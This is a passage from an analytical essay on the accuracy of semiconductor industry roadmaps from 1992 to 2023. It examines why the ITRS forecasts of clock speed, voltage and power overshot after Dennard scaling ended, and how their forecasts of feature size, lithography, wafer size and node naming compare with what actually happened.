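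The design group therefore projected that the clock cycle would shrink to 16 inverter delays at the 90 nm node and stay there. After that, without new circuit ideas, the clock would speed up only as fast as the transistors did. In his 2002 slides, Kahng put this under the heading "Speed knob running out".

The model kept the other half of the historical gain in full. Kahng's slides include the transistor table from the same edition, which gives the intrinsic delay of a high-performance transistor for each year. The System Drivers chapter equates one inverter delay with roughly 14 of these transistor delays. Readers can recompute the headline row from the table and this ratio.

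| Year | Transistor delay (trillionths of a second) | Inverter delays per cycle | Clock calculated from these (GHz) | Clock in the roadmap (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.63 | 26 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| 2005 | 0.86 | 16 | 5.19 | 5.17 |
| 2010 | 0.39 | 16 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| 2013 | 0.23 | 16 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| 2016 | 0.16 | 16 | 27.9 | 28.8 |

The small differences come from rounding in the transistor delays. The 28.8 GHz forecast was thus calculated by multiplying a predicted transistor delay by a constant and taking the reciprocal. Shorter stages account for a factor of 1.6 in the predicted 17-fold rise between 2001 and 2016, all of it by 2005, and faster transistors account for the remaining factor of 10.5.

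The forecast depends almost entirely on where the transistor delays came from. According to Kahng's slides, the goal was for transistor speed to rise by about 17% a year, the "historical rate". The headline clock row rises by an average of 16.9% a year from 2005 on, when faster transistors are the only remaining source of growth. According to the chapter on system drivers, past clock trends had also been read as requirements for future transistors. The forecast is therefore somewhat circular, because the old clock trend helped set the required transistor speed, which the design group then used to calculate the new clock trend.

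The transistor table also shows how that speed would increase leakage. To keep transistors fast as the supply voltage falls, the threshold voltage drops from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 volts in 2007 and 0.003 volts in 2013, when a transistor would barely work as a switch. The current through a switched-off transistor rises a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016. Taur's practical minimum for the threshold was about 0.2 volts, so the 2001 edition started at roughly that minimum and projected values far below it.

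### Voltage and power in the same tables

The 2001 edition's target of 0.4 volts by 2016 was slightly less ambitious than the 1999 edition's target of 0.3 volts by 2014 for the lowest-power chips. In practice, fast processors kept running at about 1 volt or more.

The clock speed forecast depended heavily on the voltage forecast, because switching power rises with the square of the voltage. Multiplying the 130 watts of 2001 by the 17-fold rise in frequency and the square of the voltage ratio, (0.4 ÷ 1.1)², gives 293 watts, close to the 288 watts that the edition allows in 2016. If the voltage is 1 volt instead of 0.4, the same calculation gives about 1,800 watts.

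Even the 293-watt figure is too low, because it assumes that the chip's total capacitance stays the same. The edition predicts that the number of transistors on a high-performance chip will rise 32-fold over five generations, at constant chip area. Capacitance per transistor falls only to 0.7 of its previous value with each generation, so the chip's total capacitance rises nearly sixfold. A chip used as heavily as before would then need well over 1,600 watts at the predicted voltage, not counting leakage.

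The design group had done this calculation more carefully in the ITRS chapter on system drivers. It warned that processors built from such transistors with existing design methods would exceed the power limits of their packages by a factor of more than 20 by 2016, unless designers put less logic on the chip or left more of it idle. Kahng's slides have a similar figure, a 25-fold improvement in power management "needed by 2016". The system drivers chapter also projects that affordable air cooling will handle 50 watts per square centimetre by the end of the period, but 288 watts on the edition's standard 3.1 square centimetre chip is 93 watts per square centimetre.

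The warning appears within a page of the clock forecast but did not affect it, because the formula for clock frequency does not include power. A designer could close the 20-fold gap by slowing the clock, among other things, but the model did not allow for that choice. The division of labour may have contributed. The 2000 update assigns the clock row to the design group and the voltage row to the transistor group, and makes the two groups jointly responsible for power.

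### The slower scenario

Kahng's slides also contain a much lower forecast, which he attributes to the 2000 update and labels "w/o Innovation". It assumes that clock frequency rises only as fast as gates get shorter, with no gains from pipelines or other design changes. Frequency then doubles every four years from 1999 to 2005 and every six years from 2005 to 2016, compared with every two years historically.

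The slide pairs each frequency with a gate length: 1.7 GHz at 65 nm, 2.4 at 45 nm, 3.4 at 32 nm, 4.8 at 22 nm and 9.6 at 11 nm. The 2001 edition schedules 65 nm gates for 2001, 45 nm for 2003 and 32 nm for 2005, which puts 3.4 GHz in 2005. The six-year doubling then gives 4.8 GHz in 2008, 6.8 GHz in 2011 and 9.6 GHz in 2014.

| Year | "Without innovation" (GHz) | 1999 edition (GHz) | Fastest sold (GHz) | Ratio, "without innovation" | Ratio, 1999 edition |
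|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2008 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2011 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2014 | 9.6 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Someone involved in the roadmap had drawn a curve that was still almost exactly right in 2008. Extended to 2016 at the same rate, the curve reaches 12 GHz, less than half the 2001 edition's figure for that year.

The curve was about right from around 2005 to 2008 only because two errors happened to cancel. It leaves out innovation that in fact continued for a few more years, so it gives about 2 GHz for 2002, when Intel was already selling 3.06 GHz chips. It also leaves out the later failure of Dennard scaling. After 2008 it climbs at 12% a year, far faster than real clocks did. It is a more modest extrapolation of the same kind, with no limit on power.

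The scenario also never became the official forecast. The three scenarios in the 2000 update's summary tables are about how soon memory chips would reach each feature size. The update used the most aggressive of the three, also called the "Best-Case Opportunity", for the values in the rest of its tables. For clock speed, the 2001 edition adopted a doubling roughly every three years until 2010 and every five years after that.

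### The 2007 revision

The 2005 edition still predicted that clock frequency would grow as fast as transistor speed, about 17% a year. By then the fastest processor on sale had stayed at 3.8 GHz for a year. The 2007 edition was the first of these editions to break the link. It restarted the clock frequency forecast at 4.7 GHz, the speed of the POWER6 server chip IBM introduced that year, and cut the growth rate to about 8% a year.

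| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 30% |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 49% |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 7.3 | 62% |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 9.2 | 68% |

According to a note under the table, the rate was lower because clock speeds had recently been slowing and because designers would have to trade speed against power to stay within "a maximum 200 watts/chip". The reasons given for the 2001 clock forecast had all concerned pipelines. The maximum power row also changed. It had climbed to 288 watts in the 2001 edition, but now it levelled off at 198 watts from 2008 onwards. Another chapter, the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Design* (2007), likewise required processor power to stay flat while the amount of logic kept growing exponentially.

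The transistor group kept its target of making transistors about 17% faster every year, so over 15 years transistors would speed up by a factor of 10.8 and the clock by only 3.1. The old rule, applied to the 2007 edition's new starting point, would have given about 51 GHz for 2022 instead of 14.3 GHz. Measured in inverter delays, the model's unit, a clock cycle would grow from 12 in 2007 to about 42 in 2022. Designers would leave most of the extra transistor speed unused or trade it for lower power.

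Why was the revised forecast still 2.5 times too high by 2022? Voltage is again a large part of the answer. The 2007 edition has the supply voltage falling from 1.1 volts to 0.65 over the 15 years. If power and capacitance stay constant, clock frequency can rise as the square of the voltage falls:

(1.1 ÷ 0.65)² = 2.9, or about 7% a year for 15 years.

That is nearly all of the 8% growth rate. The contributors may not have worked it out this way, but their clock forecast fitted their power cap only if the voltage fell on schedule. With the voltage stuck at 1.1 volts, the same arithmetic allows no growth in clock frequency.

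The voltage had already fallen behind schedule once. The 2001 edition listed 1.1 volts for 2001 and 0.7 volts for 2007, but the 2007 edition still listed 1.1 volts for 2007. The ITRS also delayed the later reductions in that edition, so that high-performance processors would reach 0.5 volts only after 2022 instead of in 2013. But it still expected the decline to resume almost at once, to 1.0 volts in 2008 and 0.9 volts in 2012.

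Later editions cut the assumed growth in clock frequency again, to about 4% a year. Even that was too high, as the record clock frequency rose by an average of 1.4% a year, from 4.7 GHz in 2007 to 5.8 GHz in 2022. The introduction to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) describes the 1990s as a time of "unusual strong correlation" between shrinking transistors and better products.

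## Did the experts see the breakdown coming?

Engineers knew the causes of the breakdown long in advance, and from 1999 on some published calculations of how hot processors would get if current trends continued. But few of them concluded that clock speeds would stall, and the roadmaps' headline tables projected fast growth in clock frequency until the 2007 edition.

The contributors to the 2001 edition foresaw much of what followed. In the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the design group projected that future processors would have several cores, or processing units, on one chip, and that the number of cores would double with each node. It expected marketing to shift from "frequency" to "throughput", and wrote that packages could not handle clock frequencies that doubled every generation. However, the group did not change its clock forecast in response to its warning about power.

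### The 2013 inquiry

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had a researcher look into whether the industry had predicted the breakdown. The researcher, who posted the results as sebnickel, read Dennard's 1974 paper, the 1995 guidelines for the following ten years, two editions of a standard textbook, Intel's account of its new gate insulator, and the roadmaps from 2001 on.

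The physics was common knowledge. Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* has the same sentence in its 1995 and 2003 editions, saying that power was fast becoming the dominant concern in CMOS design and that, unlike at the time of the earlier switch to CMOS, no new technology seemed ready to help. But nobody could look up whether someone would find another way around the problem, as the long search for a new gate insulator shows.

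The 2001 roadmap listed three reasons why clock frequency could no longer double with every generation, and the 2003 and 2005 roadmaps each listed four. The roadmaps did not include a limit on the chip's total power until 2007, two or three years after clock frequencies began to stall.

The researcher emailed several industry insiders to ask whether the earlier editions had failed to predict the breakdown, or whether the figures were ambitious targets that the industry kept until it had to admit it could not meet them. Most replies dealt with the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard addressed the question, at the end of a long and thoughtful email. He wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", that predicting the future is difficult, and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game". He added that Texas Instruments had quit much too early.

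Dennard's answer helps explain why a sensible engineer would hesitate to publish a pessimistic number. But his answer was about Moore's law, and transistors did keep shrinking even though the predictions for voltage and clock speed failed.

The researcher had no copy of the 1999 edition, got no answer from the roadmap's contact person, and paused the project before following up with insiders. The inquiry therefore contains no account from anyone who compiled the clock tables.

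### The red brick wall

The roadmaps did carry one conspicuous warning. Their tables turned red at the point beyond which there were no known solutions, and people in the industry called that point the red brick wall. The 1999 edition warned that a wall at the 100 nm node could block further shrinking by 2005. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) moved the date up to as early as 2003.

The wall came nearer mainly because the industry was moving faster. Solid State Technology reported that the 100 nm node had moved from 2005 to 2003, which brought its unsolved problems forward too. Observers also disagreed about where the wall stood. Semiconductor Digest put the 1999 edition's wall at the 70 nm node in 2008 and pointed out that earlier editions had also contained red boxes. In *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, Kahng named four requirements, including gate insulator thickness,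 for which the wall had been six to nine years away in the 1999 edition and was four to six years away in the 2001 edition. That puts the wall at 2005 to 2008 in the first edition and 2005 to 2007 in the second, so its date had hardly changed for these requirements.

The contributors warned that it "would be a serious mistake" to treat any figure, regardless of its colour, as "on the road to sure implementation". They expected the industry to reach some of the red values eventually, perhaps late, and never to reach others, either because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. Both kinds had the same colour, so nobody could tell from a table which values the contributors expected the industry never to reach. Kahng's (2002) slides also gave a second definition of a red brick, as anything that requires billions of dollars of research. By that definition,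 red indicates a need for funding more than a physical limit.

Engineers overcame many of these obstacles, usually behind schedule. The 2001 edition suggested that chips might need a new gate insulator by around 2005, starting with low-power chips. Intel introduced one in 2007, in high-performance processors. The same edition projected that transistors with gates on more than one side would arrive by about 2007, and Intel started making them in volume in 2011. In other cases the roadmap's contributors eased the requirement. According to Kahng, they had already done this for insulator thickness between 1999 and 2001. But fast processors never reached the very low threshold and supply voltages that the clock-speed forecast depended on.

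The wall was a warning mostly about the wrong danger, the difficulty of making transistors smaller. Two articles from 2000, found by the 2013 inquiry, particularly emphasized leakage through the gate insulator, which was the kind of leakage engineers could fix. The 2001 executive summary also mentions the heat of fast processors, but as work still to be done. It lists the problem under cost-effective manufacturing, separately from the challenges to performance, and responds to the expected 25-fold excess of power by stating that "design technology must achieve power limits".

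In his paper, Kahng estimated that mixing different voltages and transistor types within one core could give a roughly fivefold saving, which left another factor of five to find elsewhere. Many of the tools would have had to come from the companies that make chip-design software. They employed fewer than 6,000 research and development engineers worldwide, and Kahng estimated that they spent about $4 million a year on research that looked as far ahead as the roadmap.

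### Warnings from inside Intel

Shekhar Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research laboratory, projected the power use of future chips two years before the 2001 edition. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) assumed that frequency would keep doubling with each generation, that chips would keep growing, and that voltage would fall by 30% each time. Power would then rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010. If voltage stopped falling, power could reach about 10,000 watts.

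Those figures left out leakage. Borkar expected the current through a switched-off transistor to rise fivefold per generation for each micrometre of width, and the total width of the transistors on a chip to rise by half. With voltage falling to 0.7 of its old value,

growth in leakage power per generation = 5 × 1.5 × 0.7 ≈ 5.

He also noted that chips had already passed the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate in watts per square centimetre.

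His main remedy was to keep chips small, since one measuring 15 millimetres on a side would stay at around 100 watts. He also asked whether a 30% cut in delay per generation was still the right goal, and proposed judging new technology by energy and delay together. But he wanted the industry to keep lowering the voltage, and that part of his plan failed. The 2001 roadmap also limited chip size. Earlier editions had let chips grow, but its design group froze the area of future processors, saying that power and cost limited it. The contributors took the warning about heat seriously enough to change their plans for chip size, but they didn't change those for clock speed.

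In February 2001 the Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger addressed the industry's main conference on circuit design. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) projected processors' power consumption through 2008 from existing trends, called the result "prohibitively large for any practical application", and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. He recommended putting several processors on a chip, adding special-purpose circuits, and enlarging the on-chip memory. His closing summary still predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. That speed was around twice the figure the roadmap published later that year, and about four to six times the speed of the fastest processor on sale in 2010. He thanked Borkar, among others, for contributing to the paper.

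Gelsinger said his confidence came from an earlier Intel forecast. In 1989 the company had predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 0.25 GHz, which had seemed bold. The Pentium 4, released in late 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, so the forecast was nearly right about transistors but about six times too low on speed. Gelsinger's own forecast for 2010 was also sound on transistors, since processors did pass a billion, but it was too high on speed.

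By October 2004 Borkar's message had changed. In his slides *Gigascale Integration*, Borkar (2004) kept Gelsinger's goal of about a trillion operations a second by 2010 but advised designers to "move away from frequency alone" and rely on more integration, "of potentially slower transistors". One chart, which he credited to a 2002 talk by Andrew Grove, then Intel's chairman, shows leakage rising towards half of all power, with the note "Must stop at 50%". So Intel's leadership had been discussing this limit in public since 2002.

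### Intel changes course

By then Intel had also changed its products. In May 2004 it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to its current Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, the matching server chip. Both were fast single-core designs, and Intel brought forward its two-core processors to replace them. In October it also dropped a 4 GHz Pentium 4 it had already announced. The 2005 edition of the roadmap, published more than a year after the May cancellations, still projected that clock speeds would grow by 17% a year.

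Erik DeBenedictis, a computer engineer at Sandia National Laboratories and a member of the roadmap organisation since 2005, thinks customers forced the change. In the interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser 2014), he said that customers "rebelled" against chips that were too hot. He had found that the roadmap's 2005 edition forecast a clock speed of 28.4 GHz for 2014 and the 2007 edition forecast 7.9 GHz, while the PC processors on sale at the time of the interview ran at 4.0 GHz. He argued that if the roadmap represents the industry, the industry was still telling customers to expect faster clocks after those customers had settled on a limit of about 200 watts per chip. Muehlhauser objected that the roadmaps had anticipated the power problem for years. DeBenedictis replied that when people take projections as true and the projections then change, the record ends up with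 several "truths" about the same thing.

He is right that the products changed first and the roadmap followed. His claim that customers led the change is less convincing, because Gelsinger and the roadmap's design group had both proposed multicore processors in 2001, before anyone could buy a chip close to 4 GHz and find it too hot. Engineers had the alternative ready, but they had not told the public that it would largely replace rising clock speeds. Their forecasts had included both.

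### Targets or forecasts?

The clock figures may have been targets, values the industry needed to reach to stay on trend, rather than forecasts of what the contributors expected to see. If so, the industry missed them, but the contributors' judgement wasn't necessarily bad.

Good evidence supports this reading. The *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* says its contributors worked "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to keep following Moore's law. Their warning about red cells fits that aim. Kahng went further and wrote that the roadmap's messages to suppliers "must have some built-in overshoot". To be safe, the industry says it needs a capability a year earlier than it actually does.

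But that kind of overshoot is much too small to explain the errors. With clock frequency growing by 17% a year, asking for a frequency a year early inflates the figure by 17%. The 2001 forecast for 2010 was too high by a factor of 2.2, or about five years of growth at that rate. The forecast for 2016 was too high by a factor of 5.2, or more than ten years of growth.

The contributors also used the language of forecasting. In the foreword to the 2001 edition, they wrote that the roadmap "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. They called the dates in the tables "current best estimates" and introduced the clock rows as a way "to forecast" frequency trends. Clock speed is an odd target anyway, because chipmakers choose it when they design a processor and no supplier can deliver it. But suppliers did have to plan test equipment and packages to match it. In the 2001 table, signals on a few pins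 leave the chip at the same speed as its internal clock, which reaches 28.8 GHz by 2016.

If the roadmap's numbers were targets, that would explain why a number stayed in print when no one knew how to reach it, but not why the contributors never published a second, lower number for what they expected.

### Many groups, one table

The division of work between the groups may explain how a number got into the table without anyone finding it plausible. The design group and the transistor group each relied on the other's past trend and could treat it as a given. Even in the 2007 edition, the transistor group made its projections by running a detailed device model to meet preset targets for performance and leakage, according to Solid State Technology's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008). This would also explain why the 2007 edition projected slower clocks but still had transistors getting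 faster at the old rate.

The division of labour probably helped the clock forecast survive, and it slowed its correction, but it can't be the main reason people found such numbers acceptable. The design group wrote both the forecast and the warning about power. Gelsinger, working without a committee, also warned about power and predicted 20 to 30 GHz in the same short paper.

### The record of the pessimists

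Past experience is a better candidate for that. Gelsinger cited a forecast that had been far too cautious, and Dennard remembered people who had bet against Moore's law and lost. The switch to CMOS had solved an earlier power problem. Naffziger (2006) told colleagues that scaling no longer bailed them out, which suggests that they had come to count on it. In 2001 chipmakers were also reaching the clock speed that the existing roadmap gave for that year, and the first drafts of the new edition suggested that speeds might rise even sooner, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001).

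Discounting a warning when similar ones have failed is reasonable. Ignoring it altogether is not. Suppose that in 2001 a contributor had given the power warning one chance in three of being right, in which case the clock would stall at about 5 GHz. The average forecast for 2010 would then have been

2/3 × 11.5 + 1/3 × 5 ≈ 9.3 GHz,

which is still much too high. A range from 5 to 11.5 GHz would have been far more useful to readers, but the tables had room for only one value per year.

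Many of the earlier false alarms were also irrelevant, because they concerned how small engineers could make a transistor, while this one concerned how low its voltage could go. A good record can explain the 2001 figures but hardly those of 2005, because by then clock speeds had stalled at 3.8 GHz and Intel had abandoned its fastest designs.

The 2013 inquiry also concluded from Dennard's reply that a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. A toolmaker that prepares for a chip generation too early ties up some money, but one that prepares too late may lose its customers for the whole generation. An optimistic schedule can therefore be a sound basis for investment even if it is a poor forecast.

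### A schedule that could fulfil itself

If suppliers act on the roadmap's schedule, they also make it more likely to come true. The 2001 edition's glossary mentions that some people view Moore's law as a "self-fulfilling" prophecy. Kahng described the roadmap as a set of messages to suppliers, with an implicit promise that research money and a growing market would follow.

Sociologists had analysed this process in the 1990s. Donald MacKenzie argued that a technological trend can persist partly because engineers and managers believe it will, and build that belief into their plans and budgets. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied how a promise becomes a requirement once enough people share it, so that those who don't meet it seem to be falling behind. This happened almost literally in the clock row, where past clock speeds became a requirement for future transistors.

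If belief sustains a trend, publishing doubts could weaken it. Suppliers who read that clock speeds would stop rising might also have cut their investment in smaller transistors. The contributors also worked for competing companies, and Kahng thought that such a joint effort "cannot go beyond a certain level of accuracy". A firm that planned to stop pursuing higher clock speeds had little reason to tell its rivals through a shared document. But secrecy can't explain the 2005 edition, because Intel's decision had been public since 2004.

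This explanation fits the mixed results better than the others do. Money and coordination can bring forward a lithography tool or a new insulator, because these need only more work, but they can't change the thermal energy of electrons, which determines how low the threshold voltage can go. The 100 nm node arrived about two years ahead of the 1999 schedule, while supply voltage got stuck near 1 volt. The node's early arrival doesn't prove that the roadmap sped it up, since rivalry between chipmakers would have pushed in the same direction, and companies that finished two years early weren't just following the schedule.

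The industry also did not need the clock forecast to coordinate its work on smaller transistors. A lithography company needs to know which feature sizes its customers want and when, and it could have worked from the same dates if the forecast had held clock speed at 4 GHz. Transistors kept shrinking after the contributors finally cut the clock forecast in 2007.

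## What did the roadmaps get right and wrong about shrinking transistors?

For most of two decades, the roadmaps' forecasts of feature size were about right or too cautious. The 2001 edition, for example, correctly forecast that the half-pitch of memory chips would reach 45 nm in 2010. The roadmaps were less accurate about how big chips would get, which machines would print them and what designers would put on them.

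### The first roadmap, 15 years later

The 1992 roadmap's forecasts for 2007, shown below, come from the table that Spencer and Seidel reprinted. The feature sizes for 2007 come from Allan's (2010) slides on the 2009 edition, *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*.

| | 1992 | Forecast for 2007 | Produced in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size (nm) | 500 | 100 | 68 in memory, 76 in processors |
| Bits per memory chip (DRAM) | 16 million | 16 billion | 1 to 2 billion |
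| Logic gates per chip | 300,000 | 20 million | about 25 million |
| Area of a logic chip (mm²) | 250 | 1,250 | 107 for a mainstream chip, about 600 for the largest |
| Area of a memory chip (mm²) | 132 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| Wafer diameter (mm) | 200 | 200 to 400 | 300 |
| Processing cost per cm² of wafer | $4.00 | $3.50 | not public |

The gate count is an estimate for the 45 nm processor chip that Intel introduced in November 2007. The chip had 410 million transistors, about 300 million of which made up its 6 megabytes of on-chip memory. Dividing the remaining 110 million or so by four, the approximate number of transistors in a simple logic gate, gives the estimate.

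The feature size forecast was too cautious, since memory makers reached 100 nm in about 2004, three years earlier than forecast. Factories began moving from 200 to 300 mm wafers in 2001, and the 1992 wafer forecast was right mainly because its range would have covered almost any outcome. Chipmakers keep their processing costs private, so the forecast in the last row can't be scored precisely.

Memory capacity looks like the worst miss. Samsung was only starting to mass-produce 4-gigabit chips in early 2010, and it didn't make 16-gigabit chips until 2018, 11 years late. But the forecast was close on density, the number of bits per unit of area. Sixteen gigabits on 1,000 mm² is about 17 million bits per mm². To estimate the real figure for 2007, use

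bits per mm² = share of the chip covered by memory cells ÷ area of one cell.

Engineers measure a cell's area in squares whose side is the half-pitch. At 68 nm, one square is 0.0046 square micrometres. Cells at the time occupied six to eight squares each and together covered roughly 55% of the chip, which gives 15 to 20 million bits per mm².

The 1992 forecast implied a cell of only about three squares, which nobody has achieved, but features shrank faster than planned and made up the difference. Allan's slides forecast a cell of four squares for 2011, but the ITRS still listed it as a goal in 2015, and manufacturers were still developing it in 2025.

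What remains of the miss is chip area. Spencer and Seidel wrote that feature size and chip complexity in the table followed historical trends. Complexity is density times area, and only density kept to its trend. Large chips are expensive because a single defect can ruin one. If defects fall at random,

share of good chips = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²).

At 0.2 defects per cm², 82% of 1 cm² chips work, but only 14% of 10 cm² chips do. Memory makers reduce these losses by building in spare cells to repair some defects. Lithography machines also expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so neither of the giant chips in the 1992 table would have fit in one exposure.

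The error in chip area did little harm to the economics, because bits could get cheaper without big chips. Dividing the processing cost per area by the number of bits per area gives a cost per bit that falls by a little over 28% a year from 1992 to 2007, almost entirely because density rose.

### Nodes every two years

In 1994 the roadmap's contributors assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010, with a new node every three years. Many experts doubted the industry could keep this up, but according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the coordinating committee extended the trend.

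The industry introduced new nodes faster than the roadmaps predicted. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* describes how the contributors kept adjusting their dates. In the 1999 edition, they brought the 180 nm node forward to 1999 but left 130 nm in 2002. A year later, they concluded that nodes were arriving every two years and moved 130 nm to 2001. Both times, they expected the three-year cycle to resume immediately afterwards.

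The table below shows the half-pitch, in nanometres, that each roadmap gave for each of four years. The 1999 roadmap's figures for 2007 and 2010 are interpolated. The last two rows are Allan's record of what happened. That record follows smooth curves, so it describes the trend more than any single product.

| | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 roadmap | 180 | 120 | 100 | – |
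| 1994 roadmap | 180 | 130 | 100 | 70 |
| 1999 edition | 150 | 110 | 79 | 56 |
| 2001 edition | 130 | 90 | 65 | 45 |
| Memory chips | 157 | 103 | 68 | 45 |
| Processors | 214 | 127 | 76 | 45 |

The 1994 forecast of feature size in 2010 was too large by a factor of about 1.6. Memory chips reached roughly the forecast size about three years early, at 68 nm in 2007. The 2001 edition's size forecasts were more accurate for later years, unlike its clock forecasts, which became less accurate. Actual memory features were 21% larger than forecast in 2001, 14% larger in 2004, 5% larger in 2007 and the same size in 2010. This was partly luck, because the contributors had brought the 130 nm node forward too far but then assumed three years per node, when memory took about two and a half. Processors started well behind memory and advanced one node every two years until they caught up in 2010.

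How early the 100 nm node arrived depends on the measure used. The 1999 roadmap scheduled it for 2005. Companies started selling "90 nm" processors in 2003, which suggests the node arrived two years early, but memory half-pitch reached 100 nm in about 2004, only one year early.

The 2001 edition followed the most aggressive of the 2000 update's three timetables, which had proved the most accurate by 2010. Contributors had made this forecast much as they made the clock-speed forecast, by extending a trend and leaning towards the optimistic end. The method worked for half-pitch because engineers could keep finding new ways to print finer lines.

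Gate length, however, fell behind the forecast. The 2001 edition had processor gates shrinking to 25 nm in 2007 and 18 nm in 2010, but Allan's slides give 32 and 27 nm, so gates in 2010 were 1.5 times as long as forecast. The 2009 edition also slowed the schedule to 3.8 years per generation. Leakage was again the problem, because a shorter gate has less control over the current beneath it. After the mid-2000s, manufacturers reduced the spacing between transistors faster than they shortened the gates.

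### The machines that came late or never

Roadmaps also listed the methods that might produce each node, and these lists proved unreliable. Experts had been predicting the end of lithography with ordinary light since at least 1977, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), a report on a panel of chip industry engineers. In 1987 SEMATECH's planners considered X-rays for features of 0.35 micrometres. Spencer and Seidel wrote that the industry did not decide until 1994 to use an existing kind of ultraviolet lamp for that node.

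The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and k depends on the rest of the process but can't go below 0.25. Around 2000, the obvious next step was a shorter wavelength, from 193 nm to 157 nm. That required lenses of calcium fluoride, which manufacturers struggled to make well enough, and Intel dropped the method from its plans in 2003. Engineers kept the 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the highest practical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With k at 0.28, the two options compare as follows:

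157 nm light, no water: 0.28 × 157 ÷ 0.93 = 47 nm

193 nm light, with water: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 40 nm

The old light source did better than its intended replacement. A company that had invested in 157 nm lenses would have lost its money even though the 65 nm node arrived on time.

Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, did arrive, but very late. Adam Brand of the equipment maker Applied Materials, a 2014 panelist, remembered a 2002 presentation that called it the next big thing. Allan's slides still listed it as one of two options for processors and memory in 2013. The other was double patterning, in which a factory prints every second line and then fills in the lines between. This adds steps and cost but works with existing machines, and chipmakers used it for years.

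*What's next?*, a set of university lecture slides, lists what was holding EUV back. To process about 100 wafers an hour, a factory needed a light source of about 200 watts and a more sensitive coating, and it had neither. Their forecast that the machines would be in factories around 2018 to 2020 was right. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, started making chips with EUV in 2018 and 2019.

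The next wafer size never came. According to Allan's slides, factories would run pilot lines for 450 mm wafers in 2012 and produce chips on them between 2014 and 2016, but at the end of 2026 the largest in production are still 300 mm. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so any step that takes the same time per wafer gets cheaper per chip. But two of the 2014 panelists noted that about 80% of wafer cost was in tools that work through a wafer area by area. If the other 20% costs the same for either size, the cost per unit of area falls to

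0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 2.25 = 0.89,

a saving of 11%, in return for replacing nearly every machine in the factory. Physics allowed the larger wafer. The industry just couldn't make a good enough case for paying for it.

Forecasts of how designers would use the transistors were no better. Rob Aitken, a panelist from the chip designer ARM, recalled a much-used roadmap forecast that memory would fill 94% of a chip by 2014, which Semiconductor Engineering traced to the 2000 update. The forecast had some basis, because memory is a simple pattern that designers can repeat, while new logic circuits take many engineers to design and check. But designers found plenty of other uses for the space, such as extra processor cores and graphics circuits.

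Pessimists also made bad forecasts. Another panelist, John Kibarian, mentioned an old chart on which the share of working chips fell with each new node. People who extended the curve assumed that manufacturers would keep adding layers at the same rate, and missed that each layer was getting cleaner. Five nodes later, factories were getting good yields at 28 nm.

### When the names stopped matching the sizes

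These scores depend on measuring features, because node names are a poor guide to their size. Allan's slides show node names and feature sizes side by side for processors, though the figures from 2011 on were still forecasts when he presented them.

| Year | Node name | Half-pitch (nm) | Gate length (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | "45 nm" | 76 | 32 |
| 2009 | "32 nm" | 54 | 29 |
| 2011 | "22 nm" | 38 | 24 |
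| 2013 | "16 nm" | 27 | 20 |
| 2016 | "11 nm" | 19 | 15 |
| 2019 | "8 nm" | 13 | 12 |

In 2007 the node name was a number between the gate length and the half-pitch. This did little harm as long as the name and the half-pitch shrank at the same rate, and in this table the name stays at about 0.6 times the half-pitch.

Then companies began to use a new name for any worthwhile improvement. TSMC's "16 nm" process, for example, had a new kind of transistor but kept the wiring of its "20 nm" process. By 2023 the leading chipmakers were selling "3 nm" technology with a half-pitch of about 12 nm, by Gargini's estimate, so the number in the name had fallen to about a quarter of the half-pitch.

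Judging a roadmap by node names overstates its accuracy. The 2009 edition forecast a half-pitch of 13 nm for 2019, but the tightest wiring in the "7 nm" chips TSMC was already selling that year had a half-pitch of 20 nm. That puts the industry three to four years behind the forecast, whereas the "7 nm" name makes the forecast look slightly too cautious.

The names exaggerate progress in density even more, because density depends on the square of the size. Going from "45 nm" to "3 nm" suggests 225 times as many transistors in the same space, but the half-pitch shrank only from 76 to 12 nm, which suggests 40 times. The real gain was probably between the two, because designers also learned to build the same circuit with fewer wires side by side.

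The 2001 edition's schedule was surprisingly accurate for half-pitch, the original measure. It ends at 22 nm in 2016, and extending it at its own pace of three years per node gives 11 nm in 2022. The actual half-pitch in 2023, more than 20 years after publication, was 12 nm, which is only a year or two late.

### The last edition

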